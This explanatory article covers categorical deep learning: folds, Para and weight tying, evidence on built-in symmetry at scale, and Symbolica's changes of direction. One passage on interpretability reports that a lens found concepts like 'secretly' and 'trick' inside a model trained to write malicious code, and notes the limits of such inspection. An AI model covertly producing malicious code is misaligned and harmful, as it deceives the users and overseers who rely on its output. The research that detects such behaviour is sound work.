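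*Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024), a CyberCat Institute blog post by category theorists who call Gavranović a friend, fairly describes the paper as "a big generalisation of geometric deep learning". The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) also presents the step from equivariant maps to homomorphisms as a way to go beyond groups.

*Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) later addressed the same limit of groups by covering transformations that are partial, cannot be undone or apply only to certain types of data. It states equivariance as the condition on a natural transformation and proves that the resulting networks can approximate continuous equivariant functions. Like the older approximation theorem for ordinary networks, this result concerns which functions a network can represent, and training may still fail to find them.

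*Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (2026) discusses an extension in which the available transformations depend on the context. Images with edges need a less drastic extension. Shifting a photograph pushes some pixels out of the frame, so the shift is a symmetry of only part of the image. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) handles such partial symmetries while keeping them invertible, and suggests that relations that cannot be undone may need more general categories. Nobody has yet proved an approximation theorem for the paper's nonlinear networks.

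This freedom makes the designer's choice harder. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on choosing the right category, much as geometric deep learning's results depend on choosing the right symmetry group. A wrong choice can impose a constraint that no amount of training data will remove. For example, the layer that respects blanking has b = 0, so its left output can't depend on the right pixel, even if the task requires it to.

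## How can the same theory describe how a network is built?

For the two-pixel layer, an engineer still had to solve the condition to find the weights. In the second half of their paper, Gavranović and colleagues consider data that programs build piece by piece, such as lists and trees. For these, the condition on the network also specifies how to compute it. This is the closest they come to the link they call for between constraints and operations.

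### Lists and folds

The theory extends from symmetries to lists by keeping the monad's functor and dropping the rest of its structure. This functor is an endofunctor, meaning that it maps a category to itself. An algebra for an endofunctor F is an object X with an arrow from F(X) to X, which no longer has to satisfy any equations.

The endofunctor for lists, written 1 + A × −, sends a set X to

F(X) = 1 + A × X.

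Here A is the set of possible items, such as the numbers, and 1 is a set with one element. The plus sign stands for a choice, so an element of F(X) is either that single element or a pair (a, x), where a is an item and x is an element of X. The set of all lists of numbers is an algebra for F. Its arrow sends the single element to the empty list, [], and sends a pair (a, x) to the list x with a added in front. Applying the arrow four times gives [], then [2], then [1, 2] and finally [3, 1, 2].

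To make another algebra for F, one can take any set S, choose a starting element s₀, and choose any function c that combines an item and an element of S into a new element of S. A homomorphism from the lists to S is then a function f that satisfies

f([]) = s₀ and f(a in front of t) = c(a, f(t)).

The second equation resembles equivariance. Putting a in front of the list t and then applying f must give the same result as applying f to t and then using c to add the effect of a. But putting an item in front of a list is not a symmetry, since it produces a different list, so geometric deep learning does not cover this condition.

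The two equations determine f. The first gives its value for the empty list, and the second then gives its value for every list with one item, then for every list with two, and so on. If s₀ = 0 and c(a, s) = 1 + s, for example, f gives the length of the list. Programmers call such a function a fold. They can write the equations almost unchanged in a functional language such as Haskell, and the paper prints them in that form.

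### The recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state. At each step, a small network called the cell computes a new state from the item and the old state. The recurrent network is therefore a fold that applies the cell along the sequence, starting from an initial state. Gavranović and colleagues trace this idea to the machine-learning researcher Christopher Olah, who conjectured it in 2015 in the language of functional programming.

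Suppose the cell computes s′ = wx + us, where x is the item and s is the old state. Let w = 1 and u = 0.5, so that s′ = x + 0.5s, and let the starting state be 0. Given the list [3, 1, 2], f must compute the result for the rest of the list before it can process the first item, so the calculation begins at the end.

| Item | Old state | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 | 2 |
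| 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 + 0.5 × 2 | 4 |

The network uses the same two weights at all three steps. If every step had its own weights, the network would need six for this list and 2,000 for a list of 1,000 items, and a network built for 1,000 items would have none for item 1,001. Many recurrent networks start at the front of the sequence, which would give the states 3, 2.5 and 3.25 here. Reversing the list before the fold gives the same states.

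A fold gives a value for a list of any length, which Gavranović found missing in transformers that learn a recursive procedure for 10 or 20 steps. But the value may still be wrong. Suppose this cell has to learn to add up a list, which requires w = 1 and u = 1, but training stops at u = 1.01. The network returns about 22 for a list of 20 ones and about 170 for a list of 100 ones. The recursion is correct in both cases, but the small error in u causes a larger error in the sum as the list gets longer.

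### Trees and automata

For binary trees, the endofunctor is A + (−)². It sends X to A + X × X, so an element of the result is either an item or a pair of elements of X. The trees that belong to this endofunctor have an item at every leaf and split in two at every branching point. A fold over them needs a function l that turns an item into a state and a function n that merges two states:

f(leaf a) = l(a) and f(t₁ joined to t₂) = n(f(t₁), f(t₂)).

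A recursive neural network has this form, with the same n at every branching point. Researchers introduced these networks for the grammatical trees of sentences. In "the old cupboard", for example, such a network can merge "old" with "cupboard" before it brings in "the". The grouping can change the answer even when the order of the items stays the same. Suppose the items are 3, 1 and 2, l returns each number unchanged, and n averages its two inputs. Averaging 3 with 1 first, and then the result with 2, gives 2. Averaging 1 with 2 first, and then 3 with the result, gives 2.25.

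One appendix example in the paper mistakenly describes the cell for trees that have items at the branching points, although the endofunctor puts the items at the leaves. The unrolled network a few pages later has the right cell, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

Reversing the arrow, so that it goes from X to F(X), gives a coalgebra. Algebras suit computations that end, while coalgebras suit processes that may run forever, such as a server. One example of a coalgebra is the Mealy machine, an automaton that takes an input, produces an output and moves to a new state. A recurrent network that produces an output at every step has the same form, and Gavranović and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a Mealy machine that can learn. As with folds, a few weights can determine a lot of behaviour. For example, a network with no inputs might multiply its state by 3 to get each output and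 by 0.5 to get the next state. Starting from the state 1, it would produce 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on without end.

### Maps that carry their parameters

The equations for f treat the cell as a fixed function. They don't mention that c depends on w and u, so they can't describe training, or the difference between three steps that share two weights and three steps with six. Gavranović and colleagues therefore use a construction called Para, in which an arrow from X to Y is a parametric map. This consists of a set P of possible parameter values together with a function

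f: P × X → Y.

For a unit with two inputs, P contains every triple (w₁, w₂, b) and X contains every pair of inputs. The parametric map corresponds to the architecture, and picking one element of P gives one network. *Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026), which applies Para to chemistry, explains that treating the whole family of networks as one arrow lets researchers discuss what an architecture can represent without referring to a particular training run.

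Composing parametric maps combines their parameters. If f has parameters in P and g has parameters in Q, the composite sends the input x to g(q, f(p, x)), so its parameters are pairs (q, p). Two successive layers with 1,001,000 parameters each make a network with 2,002,000.

The paper explains this very briefly. Gavranović gives a fuller account in his doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), which he submitted to the University of Strathclyde a month after the preprint appeared. He points out that several fields have hidden inputs like these. In game theory, for instance, they are the players' strategies, and tying two parameters corresponds to making two players use the same strategy.

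In an ordinary category, one can ask whether two arrows are equal, but there is no way to record that one network is another with its parameters changed. A 2-category also has arrows between arrows. In Para these are called reparameterisations. A function r from a new parameter set P′ to the old set P turns f into a new map f′, with

f′(p′, x) = f(r(p′), x).

Earlier researchers had often settled for an ordinary category, and Gavranović explains the problem with each way of doing so. If they ignore reparameterisations, they can't model the step in which training updates the parameters. If they instead count two maps as equal whenever a reparameterisation connects them, they lose important distinctions. For example, with the layer f(w, x) = wx, fixing w at 2 is a reparameterisation, and so is fixing it at 3. A network that doubles its input and one that triples it would then both be equal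 to the layer, and so to each other.

### Weight tying as copying

Let the three steps for [3, 1, 2] have separate weights, so that the network takes six parameters (w₁, u₁, w₂, u₂, w₃, u₃). Now reparameterise it with the function that sends (w, u) to (w, u, w, u, w, u). The result is the recurrent network with two weights. In general, a map with parameters in P × P becomes a tied map when one puts the copying function Δ(p) = (p, p) in front of it:

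f′(p, x) = f((p, p), x).

Copying parameters also covers the weight tying that came from symmetry. For the two-pixel layer that respects swaps, the function that sends (a, b) to (a, b, b, a) supplies all four of the original parameters. The earlier derivation assumed a linear layer, but copying works for any kind of cell, including one with several layers and nonlinear rules.

The thesis also shows how copying affects training. The network copies a parameter to several places going forwards, then adds up the corrections from those places going backwards. In the example, increasing w only at the step that reads 3 changes the final state by 3 times the increase. The factor is 0.5 at the step that reads 1, because the next step halves the effect, and also 0.5 at the step that reads 2, because two later steps each halve an effect that starts at 2. The three factors add up to 4, so raising the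 shared weight from 1 to 1.01 raises the final state from 4 to 4.04.

Gavranović uses copying for other architectures too. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces imitations of some data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the imitations from real data. He draws the discriminator twice, once for each kind of sample, and gives both copies the same parameters so that they remain a single network. He handles a batch of examples in the same way, using many copies of a network with the same parameters.

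An engineer could write all this down without a 2-category, but the theory also explains why copying occurs. In the parametric version of the equation for f, one side processes the rest of the list with parameters p and then applies the cell with parameters q, so it needs a pair (q, p). The other side processes the whole list with a single p. The two sides can't be equal because their parameter sets differ, but they agree once copying makes q the same as p. This copying is an arrow between arrows, and mathematicians call a homomorphism lax when its equation holds only up to such an arrow. Gavranović and colleagues want this to become a formal test of whether a way of sharing weights is correct.

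### What the paper proves

Their main result about weight tying is a theorem on lax algebras for monads carried over to Para. The parameter set P of such an algebra must have copying and deleting operations that obey certain laws. For ordinary sets, the only copying operation that satisfies these laws sends p to (p, p). If copying sends p to (u(p), v(p)), then deleting the first entry must return p, so v(p) = p, and deleting the second shows that u(p) = p. The theorem therefore excludes a scheme that uses p at one step and p/2 at the next.

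The theorem is about monads, but a recurrent cell is an algebra for a plain endofunctor. For cells without parameters, an older result connects the two by showing that repeatedly applying a suitable endofunctor yields a monad with the same algebras. Gavranović and colleagues need a parametric version that turns any suitable cell into a whole network with tied weights. They conjecture that such a version holds but do not prove it. They do unroll five kinds of cell individually, and for the recurrent network that folds a list, they check that copying the weights makes the two sides agree.

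The main text makes a stronger claim, that the framework can now describe several influential networks "fully" from first principles. In his thesis, Gavranović calls the corresponding account of recursive networks a set of hypotheses based partly on unpublished research. He also says that no one seems to have used category theory to study LSTMs, the most popular recurrent networks.

The paper's most ambitious proposals are also hypotheses. One is that, with suitable algebras for its input and output, a network would be able to learn only well-typed functions, which never return, say, a word where a program needs a number. Another is that networks could learn verifiably correct arguments or code. Symbolica's commercial plans depended on something like this, but the paper does not construct such a network. It also reports no software release, and its short Haskell-style definitions are far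 from a tool that derives architectures.

In his thesis, Gavranović takes the elegance of Para as a sign that the research is on the right track, though he expects other researchers to simplify his construction of it. Elegance matters to mathematicians choosing definitions, but it is weak evidence that the definitions will help anyone design a better network. Gavranović also notes that the diagrams people use to draw parametric maps have no established formal rules, so it is not entirely clear what the diagrams can express.

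### Transformers

The theory works best for recurrent and recursive networks, but Symbolica wanted to beat transformers. A transformer uses attention instead of passing a state from one item to the next, so the equations for a fold do not describe it. The paper does not derive the transformer from the structure of a list in any other way.

In a short section of the thesis, Gavranović defines attention as a function of three kinds of input, called queries, keys and values. The queries and keys produce the scores, and the values are the lists of numbers that attention mixes. This function has no parameters of its own, because the learning takes place in the earlier layer that produces its inputs. Attention can therefore be treated as a map in Para with a trivial parameter set, but so can any other function. Gavranović concedes that "very little is known about the categorical semantics of transformers".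 He asks whether some cleaned-up version of the transformer has a universal property, meaning a description that singles it out the way the two equations single out a fold.

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) uses a version of Para whose maps are linear in both the parameters and the data. These maps can express the calculation of queries, keys and values, but not the whole of attention, because doubling every score does not double the shares that attention computes from the scores, which must sum to one. *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) instead breaks the transformer into 20 named operations, from word embedding to layer normalisation. The objects in Wang's category record which operations occur and in what order, but have no separate place for parameters.

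### What researchers have built on it

Some later work tries to extend the paper's ideas to logic. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) combines Para with Lawvere theories, which are categories that encode a set of operations and the equations they obey. One such equation is that "x and y" always has the same truth value as "y and x". According to the 2025 paper, every Lawvere theory embeds in Para, so parametric maps can express these operations and their equations. A network that obeyed the equation for "and" could still be wrong about whether x is true.

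Two 2026 papers that cite the framework address gaps it left. *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* studies universal approximation for networks based on coalgebras. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* aims to implement an algebra of deep learning as well as formalise it, which matters more to engineers because they need software that turns a specification into a network.

Other category theorists have chosen different foundations. In a March 2026 working paper, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib wrote that no formal framework yet allowed researchers to compare architectures for artificial general intelligence. They cite Gavranović and colleagues only in reviewing the field. They use "architecture" to mean the organisation of a whole agent, including how it perceives, stores knowledge and acts. Two agents with the same flow from perception to action may store knowledge quite differently. They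 describe this organisation with hypergraph categories, which can represent connections that split, merge and feed back. Para was designed for the networks that such an agent might contain, so the "all architectures" in the 2024 paper's title does not cover architectures in this sense.

*NeSyCat* (Schellhorn and Mossakowski, 2026) uses monads to combine neural networks with logic. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits. It gives the first a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and is certain that the second is a 4. A monad for probabilities uses these chances to give the formula "the digits add up to 7" a probability of 90%. With a different monad, the same rules give a classical true-or-false answer. Schellhorn and Mossakowski have published initial versions of their software in Python and Haskell, but have left differentiability, which training by calculus depends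 on, to a later paper.

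## Would networks designed this way be easier to interpret and cheaper to train?

The two-pixel layer is small enough to test Morgan's claim that anyone who can describe an architecture can describe what it is learning. The swap constraint fixes d = a and c = b but leaves a and b free. If training sets both to 1, each output is x₁ + x₂, and the layer blurs edges by removing any difference between the pixels. If training sets a = 1 and b = −1, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the layer detects edges by responding only to the difference. Both layers obey the constraint, so somebody has to look at the weights to learn which one training has produced.

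The constraint helps that person. Adding the two outputs gives (a + b)(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives (a − b)(x₁ − x₂). So every linear layer that respects the swap just multiplies the total brightness by one number and the contrast by another. If the four weights were unrelated, nobody could assume that brightness and contrast were the right terms for describing the layer. The constraint helps less in a deep network, because each rule that replaces negative totals with zero mixes the two quantities again.

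### Reading a model after training

Other interpretability research starts with an already trained model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and applied it to Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's large language models. The lens measures how a small change to a token's list of numbers partway through the model affects the scores of the words the model might produce now or later.

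For example, raising one of the numbers by 0.01 might raise the score of "done" by 0.03 in one prompt and by 0.05 in another, an average effect of 4 per unit. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts to find which words the numbers generally make the model more likely to produce, rather than their role in a single text. Applying the averaged effects to a particular token's list of numbers gives a ranking of words that a person can read.

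When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. Inside the model, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. In a model that had learned to write malicious code, it also showed "secretly" and "trick". A fair test of Morgan's claim would use this kind of planted fault. When they suppressed the representations that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning, which suggests that it was using them.

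In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues think it captures only part of the underlying structure, and only approximately. An inspector who finds no alarming words therefore can't conclude that the model is harmless. The swap constraint, by contrast, holds for every possible image, but it doesn't describe most of what a network does.

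Researchers can also check after training whether a network has learned a rule that a designer might have built in. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, without specifying which atoms were neighbours. In the early layers, attention between pairs of atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance between them, as the force between electric charges does. It dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), where engineers of specialised networks usually impose a cutoff by hand.

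To test whether attention reflected what a model had learned, they also trained transformers on artificial energies that followed a known law: 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. The exponents they recovered from the attention rose and fell with the true ones, and came closer to them as the models and datasets grew. Such laws explain only part of the molecular model's attention. The rest followed other patterns, and in places increased with distance.

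### Leaving less to explain

A defender of Symbolica could reply that a network confined to meaningful types of data leaves less to explain. Suppose a network for finding routes must store one travel time for each town, and can only add times or take the smaller of two. If it gets the time to the destination wrong, an inspector can check the stored times town by town and find the first mistake. If it stored a thousand unlabelled numbers for each town, the inspector would first have to work out what they stood for.

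This advantage depends on the type being as narrow as "travel time". "A list of 512 numbers" is also a type, but it doesn't explain what the numbers mean. A recurrent network is a fold whatever its state contains, so knowing that it is a fold doesn't help anyone interpret the state. Nobody has a list of such narrow types for a task like answering customers' emails. Training can also give a value a second, unintended use. For example, the last digit of a stored time of 20.03 minutes might encode the day of the week, if a later layer can use it.

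*Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* takes the idea much further, with units that each stand for a logical connective. Its author, Logan Nye, argues that categorical deep learning says which networks satisfy a constraint but gives no explicit procedure for constructing networks that reason logically. Nye's procedure starts from a set of logical laws. In the network for ordinary true-or-false logic, 0 means false, 1 means true, and

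x and y = σ(β(x + y − 1.5)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it does so. With β = 10, "true and true" comes out as 0.993 and "true and false" as 0.007. With β = 2, the results are 0.73 and 0.27. A larger β makes the logic more accurate but training less stable, so Nye suggests raising β gradually.

Someone inspecting such a network knows what every unit computes, but the network can learn only functions that its logic can express. For two true-or-false inputs, there are only 16 of these. Nye accepts this limit and calls the networks "specialized reasoners". Nye leaves connecting them to networks that recognise things in images or text to future work, although most of the difficulty in interpreting a complete system would remain in those recognition networks.

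The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Nye writes in the abstract that the construction makes logical violations "mathematically impossible", but proves this only in the limit as β approaches infinity and only for inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. One law of this logic is that "x and x" equals x. If another network supplies x = 0.5 to represent uncertainty, the formula with β = 10 gives 0.007 instead of 0.5, and a larger β brings the result even closer to zero. Some laws do hold exactly, such as the law that "x and y" equals "y and x".

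Nye supports the construction with proofs but reports no trained network or benchmark result in the main text. Training would need a special procedure that returns the weights to the permitted values after every step. Nye expects that the most immediate challenge will be scaling this procedure to complex theories. The paper shows that a designer can make a network's parts readable by severely restricting them, but it gives no evidence that such a network could do the work of a language model.

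### Fewer weights can still mean as much arithmetic

Networks designed this way might be cheaper to train partly because symmetry reduces the number of weights. A general linear layer between two images of 28 × 28 pixels has 784² = 614,656 weights. If shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, the layer has only 784.

This does not make the layer 784 times cheaper to run. Each of its 784 outputs still depends on all 784 inputs, so computing them directly takes 614,656 multiplications in both cases. Restricting each output to a patch of nine pixels cuts the number to 7,056, but shift symmetry alone doesn't justify that. (Faster algorithms that exploit the repetition also exist.)

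Building a symmetry into a network should reduce the number of examples it needs. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes this as turning a data budget into a computing budget. One way to build in a symmetry is to run the network on every transformed copy of the input and combine the results. With four quarter-turns, each example takes four runs, so if the network needs a quarter as many examples, the total computing stays the same. This suits a laboratory with a few hundred medical scans and plenty of chips, but not a company that has more data than it has the computing power to process.

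### Does the advantage last as models grow?

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this with a physics problem in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). Their simulations contained three to ten rigid objects that fell and collided. A network received the positions of the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict them at a third. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, should change the prediction in the same way. The researchers compared a standard transformer, which had to learn this symmetry, with a similar transformer that had it built in.

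They trained both kinds at several sizes, with computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At every budget, the best symmetric network had about half the error of the best standard one. The standard transformer's error fell as

error = 1.03 / C^0.268,

where C is the number of operations. On this formula, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computing, so the symmetry was worth a great deal. The fitted curves put the standard network's error at 2.3 times the symmetric one's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. But the uncertainty ranges for the two exponents overlap, so the experiment can't show whether the gap was really closing.

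Comparing operation counts makes the symmetric network look faster to train than it is, because chips and software run its many small operations less efficiently. The counts do include the larger number of operations it needs, about 61 per parameter for each training token compared with 6 for the standard transformer. But the symmetric network could still take up to ten times as long to train as a standard transformer with the same count, which could cancel most of a thirteenfold saving. Brehmer and colleagues expect better software to reduce the difference.

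A second experiment fixed training compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. With little data, the symmetric network did far better than the standard transformer. The researchers then trained the standard transformer on transformed copies of the examples, such as the same scene from another angle. With enough passes through the data, this data augmentation let it match the symmetric network. When the standard transformer saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the symmetric network kept its lead.

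Morgan told VentureBeat that his models would need much less data than "completely unstructured models", but Brehmer's standard transformer already had some structure. It treated the pieces of a scene as an unordered set, kept half of its attention within individual objects and moved each object as a rigid whole. In early tests, both kinds of network did substantially better when they moved objects this way than when they predicted each point separately. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding one more piece of structure, on one task. Its largest compute budget was also about a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations that the researchers give for the largest language models of the time.

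Larger tests come from chemistry, where researchers want networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them because the quantum-mechanical calculation is slow. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network, all of which pass information between neighbouring atoms, on up to 34 million examples. The error again fell as a power of the computing used, and a larger exponent means a faster fall.

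| Network | Rotations built in? | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | No | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Yes | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Yes | 0.40 | 60% |

If these trends continued, the structured networks' advantage would grow with scale, which would support Symbolica's case more than the roughly constant factor Brehmer found. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw a similar pattern when they measured training time on identical chips. Neither augmentation nor an extra penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the basic network's exponent.

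But three of the four networks respect rotations, and their exponents run from 0.17 to 0.40, a difference too large for symmetry alone to explain. The better ones also describe the arrangement of atoms in more detail, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh improved eSEN's exponent by making its description richer. EGNN, which has the symmetry but a simpler description, did only slightly better than the basic network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers, which became unstable when enlarged, and used models small enough for a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

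Two other groups compared less constrained networks with eSEN and got a different result. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a network with 730 million parameters that processes each atom's surroundings with a transformer and has no built-in rotational symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924 on the main combined measure, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. A smaller version, trained on molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. It made three times as many passes through the data, but each pass needed less computing, and the researchers estimate that training took about as much computing as it did for eSEN.

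Kreiman and colleagues report that their plain transformer, at a billion parameters, was also competitive with a specialised eSEN network on the same data and training budget. These results don't contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's measurements, because their network without symmetry was a basic one, and a better design without symmetry might have had a better exponent. Settling the matter would require comparing the best available networks of both kinds, at several sizes and on the same data, which none of the three papers does.

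### Why some leading systems dropped built-in symmetry

The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used an ordinary one with data augmentation. Google DeepMind, whose researchers had just helped Symbolica set out categorical deep learning, thus left the field's standard example of useful structure out of one of its most important products. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3 among several cases in which removing the equivariance constraint made training more stable and improved results, even though the task had the symmetry.

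A constraint restricts the route that training can take to a right answer, even when it is true of the task and so excludes only wrong answers. The specialised operations can also be slow. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the recipes for training equivariant networks are less standard, so engineers spend more time on tuning and debugging, and in industry that time is often scarcer than computing power.

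Whether to build in a symmetry also depends on how hard it is to learn. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of each example a network would need to learn a symmetry of atoms by augmentation alone. Rotations would take about 20,000, which is feasible because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms at many angles. Learning that the order in which a file lists 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30!, or about 3 × 10³². For shifts in open space, no finite number is enough, and a network trained on examples in one region would not generalise to another. Their model therefore learns rotations but has the other two symmetries built in.

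These are rough estimates, and the second looks too pessimistic. Kreiman and colleagues report that their transformer learned to ignore the order of the atoms without training on anywhere near 10³² copies, because networks can generalise from a few reorderings to the rest. They still recommend building this symmetry in, since it is easy to do.

Learning a symmetry usually leaves small errors. Bigi and colleagues used their model to relax 256,963 crystal structures into low-energy states. 70% kept their original symmetry by a strict test, and 88% did by a looser one. Some of the others may have changed for valid physical reasons, but small errors in the model can also push a perfectly balanced structure off balance. In one example, a form of titanium changed into a different crystal structure, whereas an exactly symmetric model would have left it where it was. The researchers recommend averaging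 the model's predictions over several rotations, or imposing the symmetry when it matters, so users who need an exact guarantee have to do extra work when they run the model.

Engineers can also compromise by adding a training objective that favors symmetry. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) does this with a transformer, using an objective that favors internal representations that change correctly when the molecule rotates. Performance improved more with scale with this objective than with augmentation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found no such benefit in the scaling exponent, but they tried only one simple penalty, on the network's outputs.

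### Sutton's bitter lesson

AlphaFold 3 and the work of Bigi, Kreiman and their colleagues fit Sutton's observation that general methods tend to beat built-in knowledge. Researchers had assumed for years that networks for molecules needed rotational symmetry built in, but larger datasets made it possible for networks to learn it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results conflict with Sutton's observation, and they present them as a challenge to the view that models should discover symmetries for themselves. Brehmer's experiment supports neither side clearly, because the benefit of built-in symmetry persisted but did not grow over a thousandfold increase in computing.

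The lesson also doesn't specify how much structure is too much. The transformer has plenty of structure, such as using the same weights at every position. Bigi's model learned one symmetry instead of having it built in, but kept two others built in. So the experiments give some support to Morgan's general view that architecture matters, but much less to his expectation that more structure would lower costs. The savings depend on which regularity is built in, how much data there is and how efficiently the chips run the operations.

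All these experiments concern symmetries, which geometric deep learning already covered. Symbolica's case rested more on recursion, where the argument for structure may be stronger. Recursion is more like shifts in open space than like rotations, because no finite set of examples covers every length. None of these researchers gave their networks a recursive task, so their results don't test Gavranović's argument.

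### What transformers have done since 2024

Symbolica's plan also depended on how quickly transformers would improve. In 2024 Morgan thought they were not very good at coding and reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since measured models' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

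METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even with the full 20% reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be almost 50 times GPT-4's. By May 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

So Morgan's judgement was reasonable for the models he could try in early 2024, but it predicted the next two years poorly. The measurements don't refute his complaint about reliability, because a model that succeeds half the time still fails the other half. They also don't show that a more structured network trained with the same resources would have done worse.

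Better training methods and better data can improve a model without a larger training run, and so can changes to the architecture, which OpenAI does not publish in detail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train models, wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Morgan had expected companies to find such gains by replacing the transformer, but the large laboratories found many of them while keeping it. Any new architecture now has to beat a much stronger model than the one he set out to replace.

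## Why did the company change direction, and why did its category theorists leave?

Symbolica has changed direction twice. It began with a technique called hypergraph rewriting, turned to categorical deep learning in late 2023, and since December 2025 has mainly promoted software for agents. Its research leads publicly explained the first change. The reasons its category theorists left are much harder to establish, because the main account comes from Baez, who was not at the company.

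| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Morgan leaves Tesla and founds Symbolica |
| August 2023 | Lessard joins |
| About November 2023 | The company turns to categorical deep learning |
| February 2024 | The position paper appears online |
| April 2024 | Symbolica launches publicly and announces its funding |
| May to August 2024 | Verity serves as interim director of research |
| February 2025 | Baez reports dismissals and a resignation |
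| October 2025 | Lessard leaves |
| December 2025 | Symbolica introduces Agentica |

### Hypergraph rewriting

In an ordinary network, each link joins two things. A hypergraph can also have links that join three or more. This suits a fact such as "s is the sum of x and z", which involves three quantities. To rewrite a hypergraph, a program looks for a part that matches the pattern in a rule, replaces that part as the rule prescribes, and looks for the next match.

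Suppose a program has to simplify (x + 0) × 1. The link plus(x, z, s) records that x and z add up to s, and the link times(s, u, t) records that s multiplied by u is t. Labels record that z is zero and u is one. The answer is t. The program needs only two rules:

- If it finds plus(a, b, c) and b is zero, it deletes the link and merges c with a.
- If it finds times(a, b, c) and b is one, it deletes the link and merges c with a.

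| Stage | Remaining links | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | plus(x, z, s), times(s, u, t) | t |
| After the rule for zero | times(x, u, t) | t |
| After the rule for one | none | x |

The expression equals x, and the program can list the steps that prove it. The order of the rules doesn't matter here. If the program starts with the rule for one, it merges t with s, and the rule for zero then merges s with x. The order can matter with other rules, for example if two of them replace the same link with different things.

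This example illustrates the technique, not Symbolica's system, which the company has not described. In their comment of 11 April 2024 on Baez's post, Gavranović and Lessard wrote that the original plan was to use hypergraph rewriting to make learning more efficient, and that the approach eventually proved unviable, but they did not explain why.

One general difficulty is that a program can't easily learn such rules the way a neural network learns its parameters. Training a network relies on small changes that each reduce the error a little, but a rule either matches a part of the hypergraph or it doesn't. The program may have to search through many possible rules instead. A pattern with one plus link and one times link has six places for nodes, and there are 203 ways to choose which places share a node. With a third kind of link, there are nine places and 21,147 ways, not counting the choices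 for what should replace the pattern. Researchers can make the search easier, for instance by giving candidate rules adjustable scores, so this difficulty doesn't show that the approach had to fail.

Stephen Wolfram would have been a natural adviser on hypergraphs. The Wolfram Institute's *Institute Output* lists several papers by Jonathan Gorard on the Wolfram Model, in which rules rewrite a hypergraph that represents space, and another in which he uses hypergraph rewriting to refine simulations of merging black holes. These papers are about physics, not machine learning. VentureBeat's *Move over deep learning Symbolica's structured approach could transform AI* names Wolfram as an adviser, but it came out after the company had turned to category theory. It doesn't mention hypergraphs or explain what he advised on, so his influence on either approach is unknown.

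### The turn to category theory

Gavranović and Lessard dated the change to about five months before their comment, which would be November 2023. They wrote that Gavranović had just finished his doctoral thesis on the subject, and that Symbolica then shifted much of the organisation towards this research. These dates are approximate, since Gavranović did not submit the thesis until March 2024. Category theory was already present at the company before he arrived, because Lessard had joined in August from a postdoctoral post in the subject.

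After the change of direction, they drew up a research roadmap and wrote the position paper with the Google DeepMind researchers. By April, they said, the team had already done some of the research they had planned to advocate in the paper. They gave no results, so nobody outside the team could check this.

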